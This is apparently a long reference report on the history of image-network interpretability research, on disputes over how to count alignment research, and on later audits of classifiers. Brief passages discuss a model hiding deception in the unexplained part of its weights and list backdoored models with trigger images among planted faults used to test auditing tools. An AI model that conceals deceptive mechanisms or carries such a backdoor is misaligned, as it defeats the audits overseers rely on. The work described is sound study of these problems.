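The researchers then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended label in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures did not work merely by covering up the object. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, the noodles succeeded 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

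This was better evidence than the dumbbell pictures of 2015, because the researchers used the atlas to predict a mistake and then measured how often it happened. They also found the faults without starting from examples of failure, and an auditor has to be able to do that. But they tried the patches on only one model, and they reported that some comparisons revealed no useful patch without saying how many. Patches designed by computer to fool a network were far more reliable.

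### Three descriptions of the same work

The *Distill* article does not discuss AI safety. Carter and colleagues hoped that understanding a network's hidden layers would build confidence in it, reveal where it was not doing what people wanted, and give designers more information than whether a score rose or fell. They also imagined artists using an atlas as a palette, dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it.

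*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), Google's announcement of the same day, was for a general technical audience. Carter explained the method, told the baseball story and invited readers to run the code. He hoped atlases would make machine learning more accessible and interpretable, but he did not mention safety either.

Olah and Ludwig Schubert made a safety case in OpenAI's announcement. They wrote that not understanding networks "handicaps our ability to audit neural networks" and to ensure they are safe when the stakes are high. Engineers could review critical software's code or even formally verify it, but they had much less ability to do this with a network. Olah and Schubert called the collaboration "safety-relevant research". They also compared the noodle fault to problems of fairness and bias, so safety and fairness appeared together, as they had in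 *Building Blocks*.

Both men had also worked on the *Distill* article, so the absence of any mention of safety there does not show that its authors saw no connection. OpenAI's announcement doesn't prove that the work was safety research either, since the company had a public commitment to safety and ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Someone classifying the work from the article would probably call it machine-learning science, while someone who read only the announcement might well call it safety research.

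By contrast, OpenAI's later announcement, *Microscope*, did not mention safety. It introduced a public website with pictures of every significant neuron in eight image models (nine, according to a later passage). The announcement was for interpretability researchers, who could use the site to link to a neuron, check one another's claims in seconds and save hundreds of hours of computing.

### Three claims about features and circuits

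Olah said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making* that the aim of the atlas had been to "zoom out". The next major article did the reverse. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed examining individual neurons and weights, as biologists examine cells under a microscope. They made three claims:

1. Features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, are the basic units of neural networks. Each corresponds to a neuron or a combination of neurons, and people can understand it.
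2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained for different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described its claims as speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

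Their main example of a feature was the curve detector. GoogLeNet has a family of these neurons in one early layer, each responding to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves:

- feature visualization produces curves;
- the photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the right angle;
- artificial drawings of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly;
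- as a photograph rotates, one neuron stops responding and the next one starts;
- the weights leading into the neuron look like a method for detecting curves;
- later neurons use it to detect circles, spirals and other curved things;
- a person can set weights by hand, following this understanding, and get a similar detector.

Some of the evidence came later. For example, the full account of the hand-built version appeared the following year in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which reconstructed the network's method from its weights.

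Anyone might guess that an image network would detect curves. Olah and colleagues also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first, so at least some of their findings did more than confirm what they already believed.

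*Zoom In* had much weaker evidence for universality than for its other claims, and called that evidence anecdotal. It reported that a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, appeared in several image models. If universality proved mostly false, it said, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

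GoogLeNet builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler detectors in the layer before. Each later neuron receives the output of a given early detector at several neighbouring positions, so the weights between them form a grid. The real grid for curves is 5 by 5. Here is an invented 3 by 3 grid for a neuron that detects an arch:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 | −1 |
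| Middle | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The positive weights form an arch, which suggests that the neuron looks for short pieces of curve arranged in that shape. Suppose the neuron's constant is −3, and the early detector's activation is 1 wherever it finds a piece of curve and 0 elsewhere. An arch gives

$$\max(0,\; 2 + 2 + 2 - 3) = 3$$

Pieces of curve along the middle row give

$$\max(0,\; 2 - 1 + 2 - 3) = 0$$

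If the early detector is active at all nine positions, as it might be on a repeating texture, the weights add up to 0, so the output is again 0. The neuron therefore responds to the arch but not to the row or the texture.

Olah and colleagues found this kind of pattern in GoogLeNet. Weights from early detectors at a similar angle were positive along the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Those from early detectors at the opposite angle were negative along the curve. Reading a circuit this way also leads to predictions. For example, changing the top centre weight in the invented grid from 2 to 0 should reduce the response to an arch from 3 to 1. Olah and colleagues argued that such predictions make claims about circuits falsifiable.

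The reading is still a simplification. The researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and their grids merged two steps of the network's calculation, ignoring an operation between them that sets negative numbers to zero. *Zoom In* also describes larger circuits. In one, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately over several layers, with each pathway suppressing the other, and then combines them into neurons that respond to both.

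### Cars stored in dog detectors

Another middle-layer neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. OpenAI used this circuit in its *Microscope* announcement as an example of a claim other researchers could quickly check.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature from this clean detector over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and thought it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. For example, suppose a car slightly activates four dog neurons at once, while a dog strongly activates only one. A later layer can tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

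Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, such as the one in *Feature Visualization* that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called these neurons a major challenge for their approach. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into neurons with one meaning each or to train networks that did not mix meanings, but they had not yet done either.

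### Ten neurons in detail

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) examined the ten curve neurons of one layer to try to settle a disagreement among interpretability researchers about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images at all. They wrote that if every neuron did, it might be possible to reverse-engineer a network completely.

The most laborious experiments used a single neuron, which was active in only 11% of cases across the photographs. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each image. When the neuron responded strongly, the image reliably showed a curve.

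But strong responses were very rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers put this down at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For example, if 890,000 out of a million images leave the neuron inactive and a person mistakenly labels 1% of those as curves, the neuron will seem to have missed 8,900 curves.

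They therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency:

$$\text{contribution of level } a = a \times P(a)$$

$P(a)$ is how often activation level $a$ occurs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases and 600 in 0.1%. Multiplying each activation by its frequency gives contributions of 0.9 and 0.6, so the rare strong responses provide 40% of the total. For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%.

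Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining 45%, which came from other images, to labelling errors and noisy images. They visualized which earlier neurons had caused the response and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. They suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting them. This is plausible, but the visualization shows what the network's own earlier detectors responded to, so a second person looking at the images would have been a more independent check.

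Artificial drawings gave clearer results. A simple curve with the right angle and curvature could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the photographs. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Knowing what a neuron usually detects is therefore not enough to predict its response to an image designed to fool it.

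The researchers had expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They were not very worried about what this meant for a complete account of the network, because they could understand the basics of a family of neurons at a glance. The basics may be enough for a catalogue of features, but a safety auditor also needs to know about rare secondary functions, which take longer to rule out.

*Curve Detectors* makes no safety argument. It mentions self-driving cars and medical research only as fields where detecting curves is useful. The paper was aimed at readers who doubted that neurons could be meaningful, and the researchers wrote that convincing them that curve detectors exist would be a substantial step forward.

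### The charge of weak hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel they understand something even if the picture is inaccurate, and researchers who inspect examples by eye may pick the ones that suit them, perhaps without meaning to. Leavitt and Morcos said intuition had misled researchers in two areas, saliency maps and the study of single neurons. Their examples of work on single neurons included *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks* and *Zoom In*.

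They pointed out that a picture may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour. If a neuron responds to random static, the single best image for it may be a plain grey square. Even an accurate picture does not show that the neuron has a distinct job or that the network needs it. In earlier experiments, they had trained networks with a penalty for neurons that responded more to some labels than to others. The networks generally managed without such neurons, and some performed better.

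This result applies only indirectly to curve detectors, which respond to a shape found in images with many different labels. *Curve Detectors* also answers some of the criticism, because it examines the neuron's whole range of activation and uses measurements as well as pictures. But it mainly establishes that curve detectors exist, and Leavitt and Morcos considered proof of existence a weak result.

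The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the basic units of networks, allows a feature to be a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A stronger hypothesis is that a network needs its individual curve neurons. If so, switching one off should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that neuron is. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage. Neither *Zoom In* nor *Curve Detectors* reports this experiment, and either result would be compatible with the first claim. An experiment can therefore refute a claim about one circuit fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what would refute the general claim about features.

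The accusation of hand-picking also has some merit. *Zoom In* presents a few especially clear examples, almost all from GoogLeNet, which *Building Blocks* had chosen for its unusually meaningful neurons. The *Microscope* website partly addressed this by letting anyone look up the neurons that the articles had left out. A later study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, sampled 50 neurons from one layer of CLIP, a newer model that matches images with captions. The researchers classified 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as not yet interpretable. They judged the neurons themselves, but a sample is better evidence about the typical neuron than a set of chosen examples.

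### Natural science or groundwork for alignment

Olah and colleagues called their approach natural science. They wrote that people usually judged interpretability by benchmark scores or user studies, but that researchers could also study a network like an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. They acknowledged that interpretability researchers worried that others saw their work as too qualitative, and replied that the discovery of cells had been qualitative as well. Olah had first presented the ideas in a 2019 keynote at a workshop on visualization and AI.

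*Zoom In* contains no explicit safety argument. Its acknowledgements list more than 30 colleagues and friends, including Amodei, Hubinger, Daniel Filan and Daniel Dewey, who all worked on AI safety. Their inclusion shows little more than contact with the safety community.

The case for calling the work alignment groundwork depends mostly on what other people hoped to do with it. Hubinger's post on *Zoom In* recommended the article to readers interested in alignment, but he too praised it mainly as science, because it gave other researchers specific claims to build on. A commenter worried that people might learn to tell good stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing deception in the other 5%. Someone replied that the article addressed a scientific question and not that danger directly, though understanding networks might have to come before any application. The same person suggested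 rebuilding a network from the 95% and measuring how much worse it performed. This would test the explanation, but like Goh's proposal to judge a readable network by its accuracy, it could miss a very rare behaviour, which would barely affect the score.

Another commenter thought that important mechanisms were unlikely to end up in the unexplained 5% unless the model was hiding them, so developers could use partial transparency to steer training away from deception before a model learned to hide anything. A further reply questioned this, because a network might, without any intent to conceal it, carry out an important calculation in a way that was hard to untangle.

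*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay that reviews the circuits work at length, makes the case for it as alignment research more directly. It argues that training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody specified, and that guarding against this in every situation probably requires some understanding of a system's internal workings. It also raises three difficulties. Labelling every neuron may be impractical in large models, the method works only if a network divides into fairly separate parts, and people's labels for neurons are subjective. For example, a hidden neuron that seems to detect curves has no official label to check against, unlike an output neuron for "Labrador retriever".

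In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Rob Wiblin suggested that Olah had spent about eight years contributing to the alignment problem in one form or another. Olah said he had no very confident view of what the safety problem was and preferred to study real systems. He valued small circuits because people could establish objectively what they did, and he hoped to build an understanding of whole networks from them. Ideally, he said, people would understand a powerful system completely. If that proved impossible, they might still be able to tell whether it was being manipulative at a given moment, or at least catch some of its faults.

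He agreed that scale was the main weakness of the approach. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and constants), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

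## How counts of alignment researchers and papers treated interpretability

Anyone counting alignment research had to decide whether to include articles such as *Zoom In*, which alignment researchers read but which made no explicit argument about safety. Riedel and Deibel gave the most detailed rules in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a December 2020 post. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

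### A database for donors

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research. They tried to include every paper, book and similar work that safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016. They collected about 360 of these and added about 570 other items less systematically.

They included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI go well and its contents helped with that challenge. They left out any paper that people would probably have written "even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns". They explained that far too many papers are merely relevant to safety, and that without this rule they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples. A paper did not have to mention TAI, because some researchers avoid mentioning it for the sake of appearances. They admitted that judging motivation was subjective.

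Riedel and Deibel named deep-learning interpretability and autonomous vehicles as near-term topics on the borderline of TAI safety. They warned that borderline papers have wider audiences and can dominate a list of the most cited work. The database has tags for ambiguous and rejected papers but no category for transparency, so its totals do not show how many interpretability papers they include.

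For 2019, the two counted 73 technical safety papers from safety organisations and 92 from all organisations, so about a fifth came from elsewhere. The figures for 2020 were 50 and 82, a drop they could not explain. When they included web content such as blog posts, the total rose from 125 items in 2019 to 161 in 2020. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures.

The count of papers from outside safety organisations is probably the least complete. Safety organisations could send lists of their own work, but Riedel and Deibel had to find other papers by searching reviews and other literature. They listed 17 safety organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind but not Google Brain. They generally linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. *Feature Visualization* and *Building Blocks* came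 from Google, so they fell outside the part of the database that was meant to be complete, regardless of their authors' motives. *Zoom In* came from OpenAI, so it was eligible if it passed the test of motive.

### Steinhardt's objections and Riedel's replies

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought this approach favoured the safety organisations too much. In comments on the post, he compared two 2019 papers on making image classifiers robust, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The database included one, *AugMix*, but not the other, on common corruptions of images, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for that year. According to Steinhardt, the main difference was that *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind. He worried that the bias would hurt doctoral students most.

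He also thought the database treated verification unevenly. It included a paper on verifying neural networks that he had written with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, but not similar work from Zico Kolter's group. Yet it had a fairly comprehensive list of DeepMind's work on robustness, some of which followed up one of the Kolter group's papers.

Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer emails. He considered the Hendrycks papers very borderline, because he thought people would have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. He added the papers Steinhardt had named but expected to drop them at the next review, and said he would drop most of the similar DeepMind papers too.

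Steinhardt answered that most of the included papers from DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would fail the same test. He agreed that others would probably have produced similar papers within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require a paper to be that hard to replace. He also suspected that judging motive meant relying on an organisation's branding. Riedel conceded that this could contribute to the bias. In a later discussion, someone who had spent about two hours on academic papers and websites reported that the work was quick to summarise but its motivation was hard to work out.

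Riedel then explained that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results for TAI safety, not whether the authors were altruistic. This test differs from the published one, and the two can give different results for interpretability. Someone could believe that research on curve detectors is unusually likely to help with TAI safety, and also that curious researchers would have done it anyway. The research would then pass the test Riedel gave in the comments but fail the one in the post.

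Steinhardt also thought that if a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and got little attention from academics, their papers would reliably have made the list. In reality, academics had taken up verification because two early papers showed promising ways forward. That seemed strictly better to him, yet it made the papers look less like safety research. Riedel said MIRI would have explained the connection to TAI, making it easier for him to see. He preferred to resolve such inconsistencies by excluding everything involved, so he thought the hypothetical MIRI papers should not have made the list either.

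The same problem arises for interpretability, because by 2018 many academics were working on saliency maps for reasons unrelated to advanced AI, so any single paper on them looked replaceable. Steinhardt suggested including at least the early papers that began an important line of TAI-relevant research, such as the first ones on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea but said that he and Deibel lacked the technical expertise to recognise such papers, and that the database was a side project. Under Steinhardt's rule, the case for including the 2013 saliency-map paper would depend on whether attribution had become important for TAI safety, which was far from settled in 2020.

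### Yearly reviews and headcounts

A reviewer writing under the name Larks had also published yearly reviews of AI safety research for donors since 2016. Riedel and Deibel listed these reviews among their sources and thanked Larks for feedback, so the two counts are not independent.

Larks mostly went organisation by organisation. The 2018 review left out work on autonomous cars, unemployment and bias unless it had some direct bearing on AGI safety. Its entry for Google Brain discussed three pieces of work, all on adversarial examples, although people there had also worked on *Building Blocks* and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that year. The adversarial examples researchers were close to the interpretability researchers. Justin Gilmer, for example, was the lead author of one of the three pieces and had also worked on *Sanity Checks*. Larks said there had not been time to cover a lot of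 research, so the omission does not prove that Larks considered interpretability and rejected it.

The entry for CHAI included a paper on copying a model by asking for its gradients, the numbers a gradient saliency map displays. It was presented as a contribution to the debate about making AI models explain themselves. Larks did not think that debate very important, but saw some relevance to learning what people value. *Sanity Checks*, which might be classified under the same topic, did not get an entry.

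Another survey of the period, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, calls interpretability relevant to alignment but barely covers it, mainly because the reviewer had not been following the field. The review's sparse coverage is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much time alignment researchers spent on interpretability.

Counts of people vary even more. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, collected several of them:

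| Count | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers on the Alignment Forum | 37 | People who had posted since late 2018 and, to Leech's knowledge, worked full time |
| Everyone who had posted there | 94 | The same period, including part-time researchers |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in 2017 | Fewer than 100 | People working on how to make AI safe |
| Larks's 2019 review | About 110 | AI researchers who published that year |
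| A Google Group run by 80,000 Hours | 400 | Almost all junior |
| AI Watch, a list kept by Issa Rice | 778 | A raw count, with many inactive people and others who worked on existential risk in general |

The largest figure is 21 times the smallest. Much of this difference comes from how involved someone has to be to count as a researcher, and would remain even if everyone agreed on whether interpretability is alignment research.

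Leech also quoted Seb Farquhar's 2018 estimate of AI safety spending, which was $9.09 million. In a footnote, Farquhar excluded anyone who worked "for other reasons" on verification, auditing or transparency. Whether a transparency researcher counted therefore depended on their reasons for doing the work.

### Leech's case for a larger field

Leech argued that the usual estimates were too low because they ignored academics whose work helped with AI safety without being about it. His clearest example was transparency, which he called "a huge academic fad" but thought relevant to AI capabilities, the safety of current systems and the alignment of AGI. Hubinger had recently summarised 11 proposals for aligning AGI, and Leech counted six that relied on transparency as a core mechanism.

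He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research with this formula:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

$C$ is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, and $S$ is the share on short-term safety. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and $SL$ is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. Leech estimated that roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI.

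Suppose, with invented values, that there are 90,000 academics, $C$ is 90%, $CS$ is 10%, and $S$ and $SL$ are both 5%. Then $SR$ is 0.0045 + 0.0025 = 0.007, or 630 people. Leech assumed that such work was worth 80% less per unit than explicit work on AGI, so the 630 would equal 126 dedicated researchers. That is more than most estimates for the whole field. But if $SL$ is 1% instead of 5%, the 126 falls to about 25. Leech had little confidence in his particular numbers but was confident that academics made a notable contribution.

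A commenter, Buck, thought the discount for academics should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention from people who are trying to solve it. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If there were 100 of them, the academics would be equivalent to about 43 more. The invented example had 630 academics, so each would count as about 7% of a dedicated researcher, a 93% discount. Another commenter observed that nobody says animal welfare gets enough attention just because many academics study animals.

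These objections are about how valuable the academic work is and what it implies for donors, and they do not show that the work was irrelevant. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting heads, but said a headcount was easier.

A later survey he co-wrote, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, draws the line differently and describes "nonambitious interpretability" as safety but not alignment. On that view, most saliency research would probably be safety work, while trying to reverse-engineer a whole network might be alignment.

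### Counting by topic and by stated purpose

When papers are counted by topic, interpretability research qualifies without any guess about the researchers' motives. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an example. Its three areas are robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and a group of papers about AI risks and futures appears in an appendix. Riedel and Deibel had put CSET on their list of safety organisations, so even the organisations on that list did not all define safety research as Riedel and Deibel did.

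Other researchers did not simply classify work as alignment research or not. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) compares alignment research with separate collections of 1,679 articles from adjacent fields and 1,000 from unrelated ones. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores whole areas out of ten for helpfulness. Robustness in unfamiliar conditions gets 1, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that MIRI favoured, gets 3. The post describes these scores as "entirely subjective". They are more informative than a yes-or-no classification, but anyone who wants a total must still choose a cut-off or weights.

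Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, selected papers by their stated purpose. They searched two large indexes of academic publications for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained some form of "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates. They excluded a paper if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, but did not consider whether anyone would have written it without that need.

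The 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed include some of the research that Riedel and Deibel thought borderline. Lack of monitoring was the second most common risk in these papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose two examples of research on it, one on sanity checks for saliency maps and one on concept activation vectors.

An interpretability paper that used none of their three search words could enter their count only through citations. They also left out forum posts and most work without peer review, which excludes much of what Larks reviewed. Their count and Riedel and Deibel's are not good substitutes for each other, because the two had different purposes. Their broad rule suits their aim of showing that AI safety is much broader than concern about existential risk. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors concerned about TAI, so they were less interested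 in papers that would have appeared anyway.

### Two saliency researchers with AI risk fellowships

Funding seems a more objective test than motive, and Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, supported two of the best-known saliency researchers. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven fellows, including Ruth Fong, who had written the paper on meaningful perturbations with Andrea Vedaldi. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists eight, including Julius Adebayo, first author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The 2018 class received about $1,245,000 and the 2019 class about $2,325,000, each over five years. Daniel Dewey, who is thanked in *Building Blocks* for conversations about safety, investigated both grants.

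The money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Its selection criteria included academic excellence and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a central focus of research. The University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* repeats these criteria. So the funder evidently believed that both students cared, or might come to care, about the long-term effects of AI.

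But the fellowships did not pay for the papers that made Fong and Adebayo well known. Fong's paper on perturbations appeared in 2017, and she became a fellow in May 2018. *Sanity Checks* came out in October 2018, seven months before Adebayo's award. Fellows also had a "broad mandate" to decide what research was most valuable. According to her profile, Fong wanted to understand, explain and improve the internal representations of neural networks. Adebayo's profile covers privacy, security, bias, fairness and robustness, and mentions interpretability only as part of his earlier master's work. Another 2019 fellow, Pratyusha Kalluri, worked on interpretability and hoped it could help bring about "a more radical and equitable AI future".

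Other fellows' work shows how misleading a count by funder could be. Noam Brown had built the first AI system to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is capabilities research by almost any definition. Larks reviewed the 2018 class's published work that December and found most of it not very relevant to AI safety, though he thought it was too early to judge. The fellowships are good evidence that an AI risk funder was interested in people who studied saliency maps, but weak evidence that their research was about alignment.

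### Twelve works under five rules

The choice of rule is easier to assess with particular works, so the table below covers 12 interpretability works that appeared before GPT-3. This report has already described all of them except *Network Dissection* (2017), from MIT, which labels hidden neurons by checking whether they are active on the parts of an image that people have marked as, for example, a lamp or a striped texture.

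The judgements are this reference's own. They use five rules:

- **Stated motive:** the work gives the safety or alignment of AI as a reason for the research.
- **Counterfactual motive:** people would probably not have produced it without concern about advanced AI.
- **Funder or employer:** an author worked for, or the work had money from, one of Riedel and Deibel's 17 safety organisations.
- **Subject matter:** the work is about getting AI to pursue what its designers intend.
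- **Later use:** by the end of 2020, someone writing about alignment had drawn on it or recommended it for that purpose.

A question mark means that the evidence does not settle the matter.

| Work | Stated motive | Counterfactual motive | Funder or employer | Subject matter | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency maps (2013) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| LIME (2016) | No | No | No | No | ? |
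| Grad-CAM (2016) | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Integrated gradients (2017) | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Meaningful perturbation (2017) | No | No | No | No | ? |
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | No | No | No | No | ? |
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | No | ? | No | No | Yes |
| TCAV (2017) | ? | No | No | No | ? |
| *Building Blocks* (2018) | Yes | ? | No | ? | Yes |
| *Sanity Checks* (2018) | No | No | No | No | ? |
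| Activation atlases (2019) | ? | ? | Yes | No | ? |
| *Zoom In* (2020) | No | ? | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these cells could reasonably be filled in differently. The TCAV researchers hoped to make models "reflect our values", which might mean alignment or ordinary ethics. The *Distill* article on activation atlases gives no safety motive, but OpenAI's announcement of the work does. *Building Blocks* has a question mark under subject matter because it includes a passage on giving a model feedback about its reasons.

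The question marks under counterfactual motive are all for work by Olah's group. Olah was interested in interpretability before he made a safety case for it, so he would probably have done much of this research anyway, but his co-authors, employer and choice of topics might have been different. We can't know what would have happened in 2017 if nobody had worried about advanced AI, so the rule gives no firm answer for the works that people argue about most.

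The "yes" for gradient saliency maps is generous, since it rests on a citation in Christiano's 2018 post. The same column has question marks where no example was found, because someone may still have used the method.

### Effect on the share of prosaic work

People who say that the AI risk field neglected neural networks before GPT-3 are making a claim about a fraction. Larks found about 50 paper-sized pieces of work for 2019. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of a collection of 50 were prosaic, or 40%. All 12 interpretability works concern neural networks of the kind people were already building, so any that count as alignment research will count as prosaic. If a rule admits $k$ of them, the share becomes

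$$\frac{20 + k}{50 + k}$$

The table gives this share for each rule. Where the share is a range, it runs from counting every question mark as "no" to counting every one as "yes". The last column applies each share to a hypothetical set of 120 interpretability works. The bottom row uses CSET's approach, which counts interpretability as a topic.

| Rule | Works admitted | Prosaic share with the 12 works | Prosaic share with 120 such works |
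|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 0 to 1 | 40–41% | 40–50% |
| Counterfactual motive | 0 to 4 | 40–44% | 40–67% |
| Stated motive | 1 to 3 | 41–43% | 50–63% |
| Funder or employer | 2 | 42% | 57% |
| Later use | 4 to 12 | 44–52% | 67–82% |
| Interpretability as a topic | 12 | 52% | 82% |

With a dozen interpretability works, most of the counting rules barely change the result. With 120, interpretability's share ranges from 40% to 82% depending on the rule. The real interpretability literature was far larger, so a count that included all of it would consist almost entirely of interpretability.

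The last column probably exaggerates the effect of the rules about motive and employer. A third of the 12 works come from Olah and his colleagues, who were unusually close to the safety community. Ordinary papers on saliency maps far outnumbered theirs, and hardly any of those would meet the rules. A count by stated motive or employer would therefore most likely include a small group of interpretability papers and raise the prosaic share modestly.

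The right counting rule also depends on the claim. If someone says that people worried about AI risk ignored neural networks, what matters is what those people chose to work on, so motive and employer are relevant. If the complaint is instead that alignment researchers had little knowledge of neural networks to build on, the later-use rule fits better, because a useful paper counts in full even if its authors had never heard of alignment. Much of the confusion arises because people defend the first claim with a narrow count and attack it with a broad one.

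### Papers and people

Counting people can give a different result from counting papers, even with the same rule. Olah co-wrote four of the 12 works. Those four works list 21 authors in total, but only 11 different people. Counting them would therefore give four papers or 11 researchers, and possibly fewer researchers if the count included only those who worked on interpretability full time.

Counting people also brings in their other interests. Fong and Adebayo could enter a headcount through their fellowships, although their best-known papers would not count under any rule based on motive or funding. A simple headcount also treats someone who spends a tenth of their time on safety the same as someone who works on nothing else. Leech's figures of 94 and 37 for the same forum show how much this matters.

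Publication habits also affected the counts. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and Larks found that it had published essentially nothing that year. For 2020, Riedel and Deibel listed only some blog posts from MIRI and papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. MIRI was also the best-known organization doing work that did not assume advanced AI would resemble today's machine learning, though about half of its research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda.

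Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 40 of whom do prosaic work, and 20 of the other 60 belong to an organisation that publishes nothing. Prosaic researchers make up 40% of the field. If everyone outside that organisation writes one paper, prosaic work accounts for 40 of the 80 papers, or 50%. This ten-point difference arises regardless of whether saliency maps are counted as alignment research.

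## What later tests showed about the claims of the period, 2021 to 2026

Olah's plan for auditing assumed that interpretability tools could reveal a fault in a model before its release. In the early 2020s several groups tested this by planting faults in models and checking whether the tools found them. The image tools of the 2010s mostly did badly. By then many in the field had moved on to language models, where newer tools have had some success and researchers have found another use for the mathematics behind saliency maps.

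### Image classifiers with planted faults

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether interpretability tools produce noticeably different pictures for a faulty model and a normal one. Jacob Steinhardt had earlier criticised Riedel and Deibel's database. Denain and Steinhardt compared 12 normal copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 24 abnormal versions. The normal copies differed only in the random numbers used in training.

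Ten of the 24 had stark faults. They came from unusual kinds of training, such as training on very noisy photographs, and most were less accurate than normal models. The other 14 had subtler faults:

- six had a backdoor, a planted rule that makes the model misclassify any image containing a certain trigger;
- four had trained on photographs, some or all of which had the number of the correct label printed in a corner;
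- three had never seen one of the 1,000 classes, such as backpacks;
- one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

Denain and Steinhardt tried four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualization, the caricature. To make a caricature, the computer generates an image that exaggerates how one layer responded to a photograph. For each method and photograph, they calculated an anomaly score:

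$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the model's picture to the normal models' pictures}}{\text{average distance between the normal models' pictures}}$$

Distance here is a measure of how different two images look to people. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 photographs and counted a fault as detected if the model scored higher than all 12 normal ones. Their results work out as follows:

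| Method | Stark faults detected (of 10) | Subtle faults detected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
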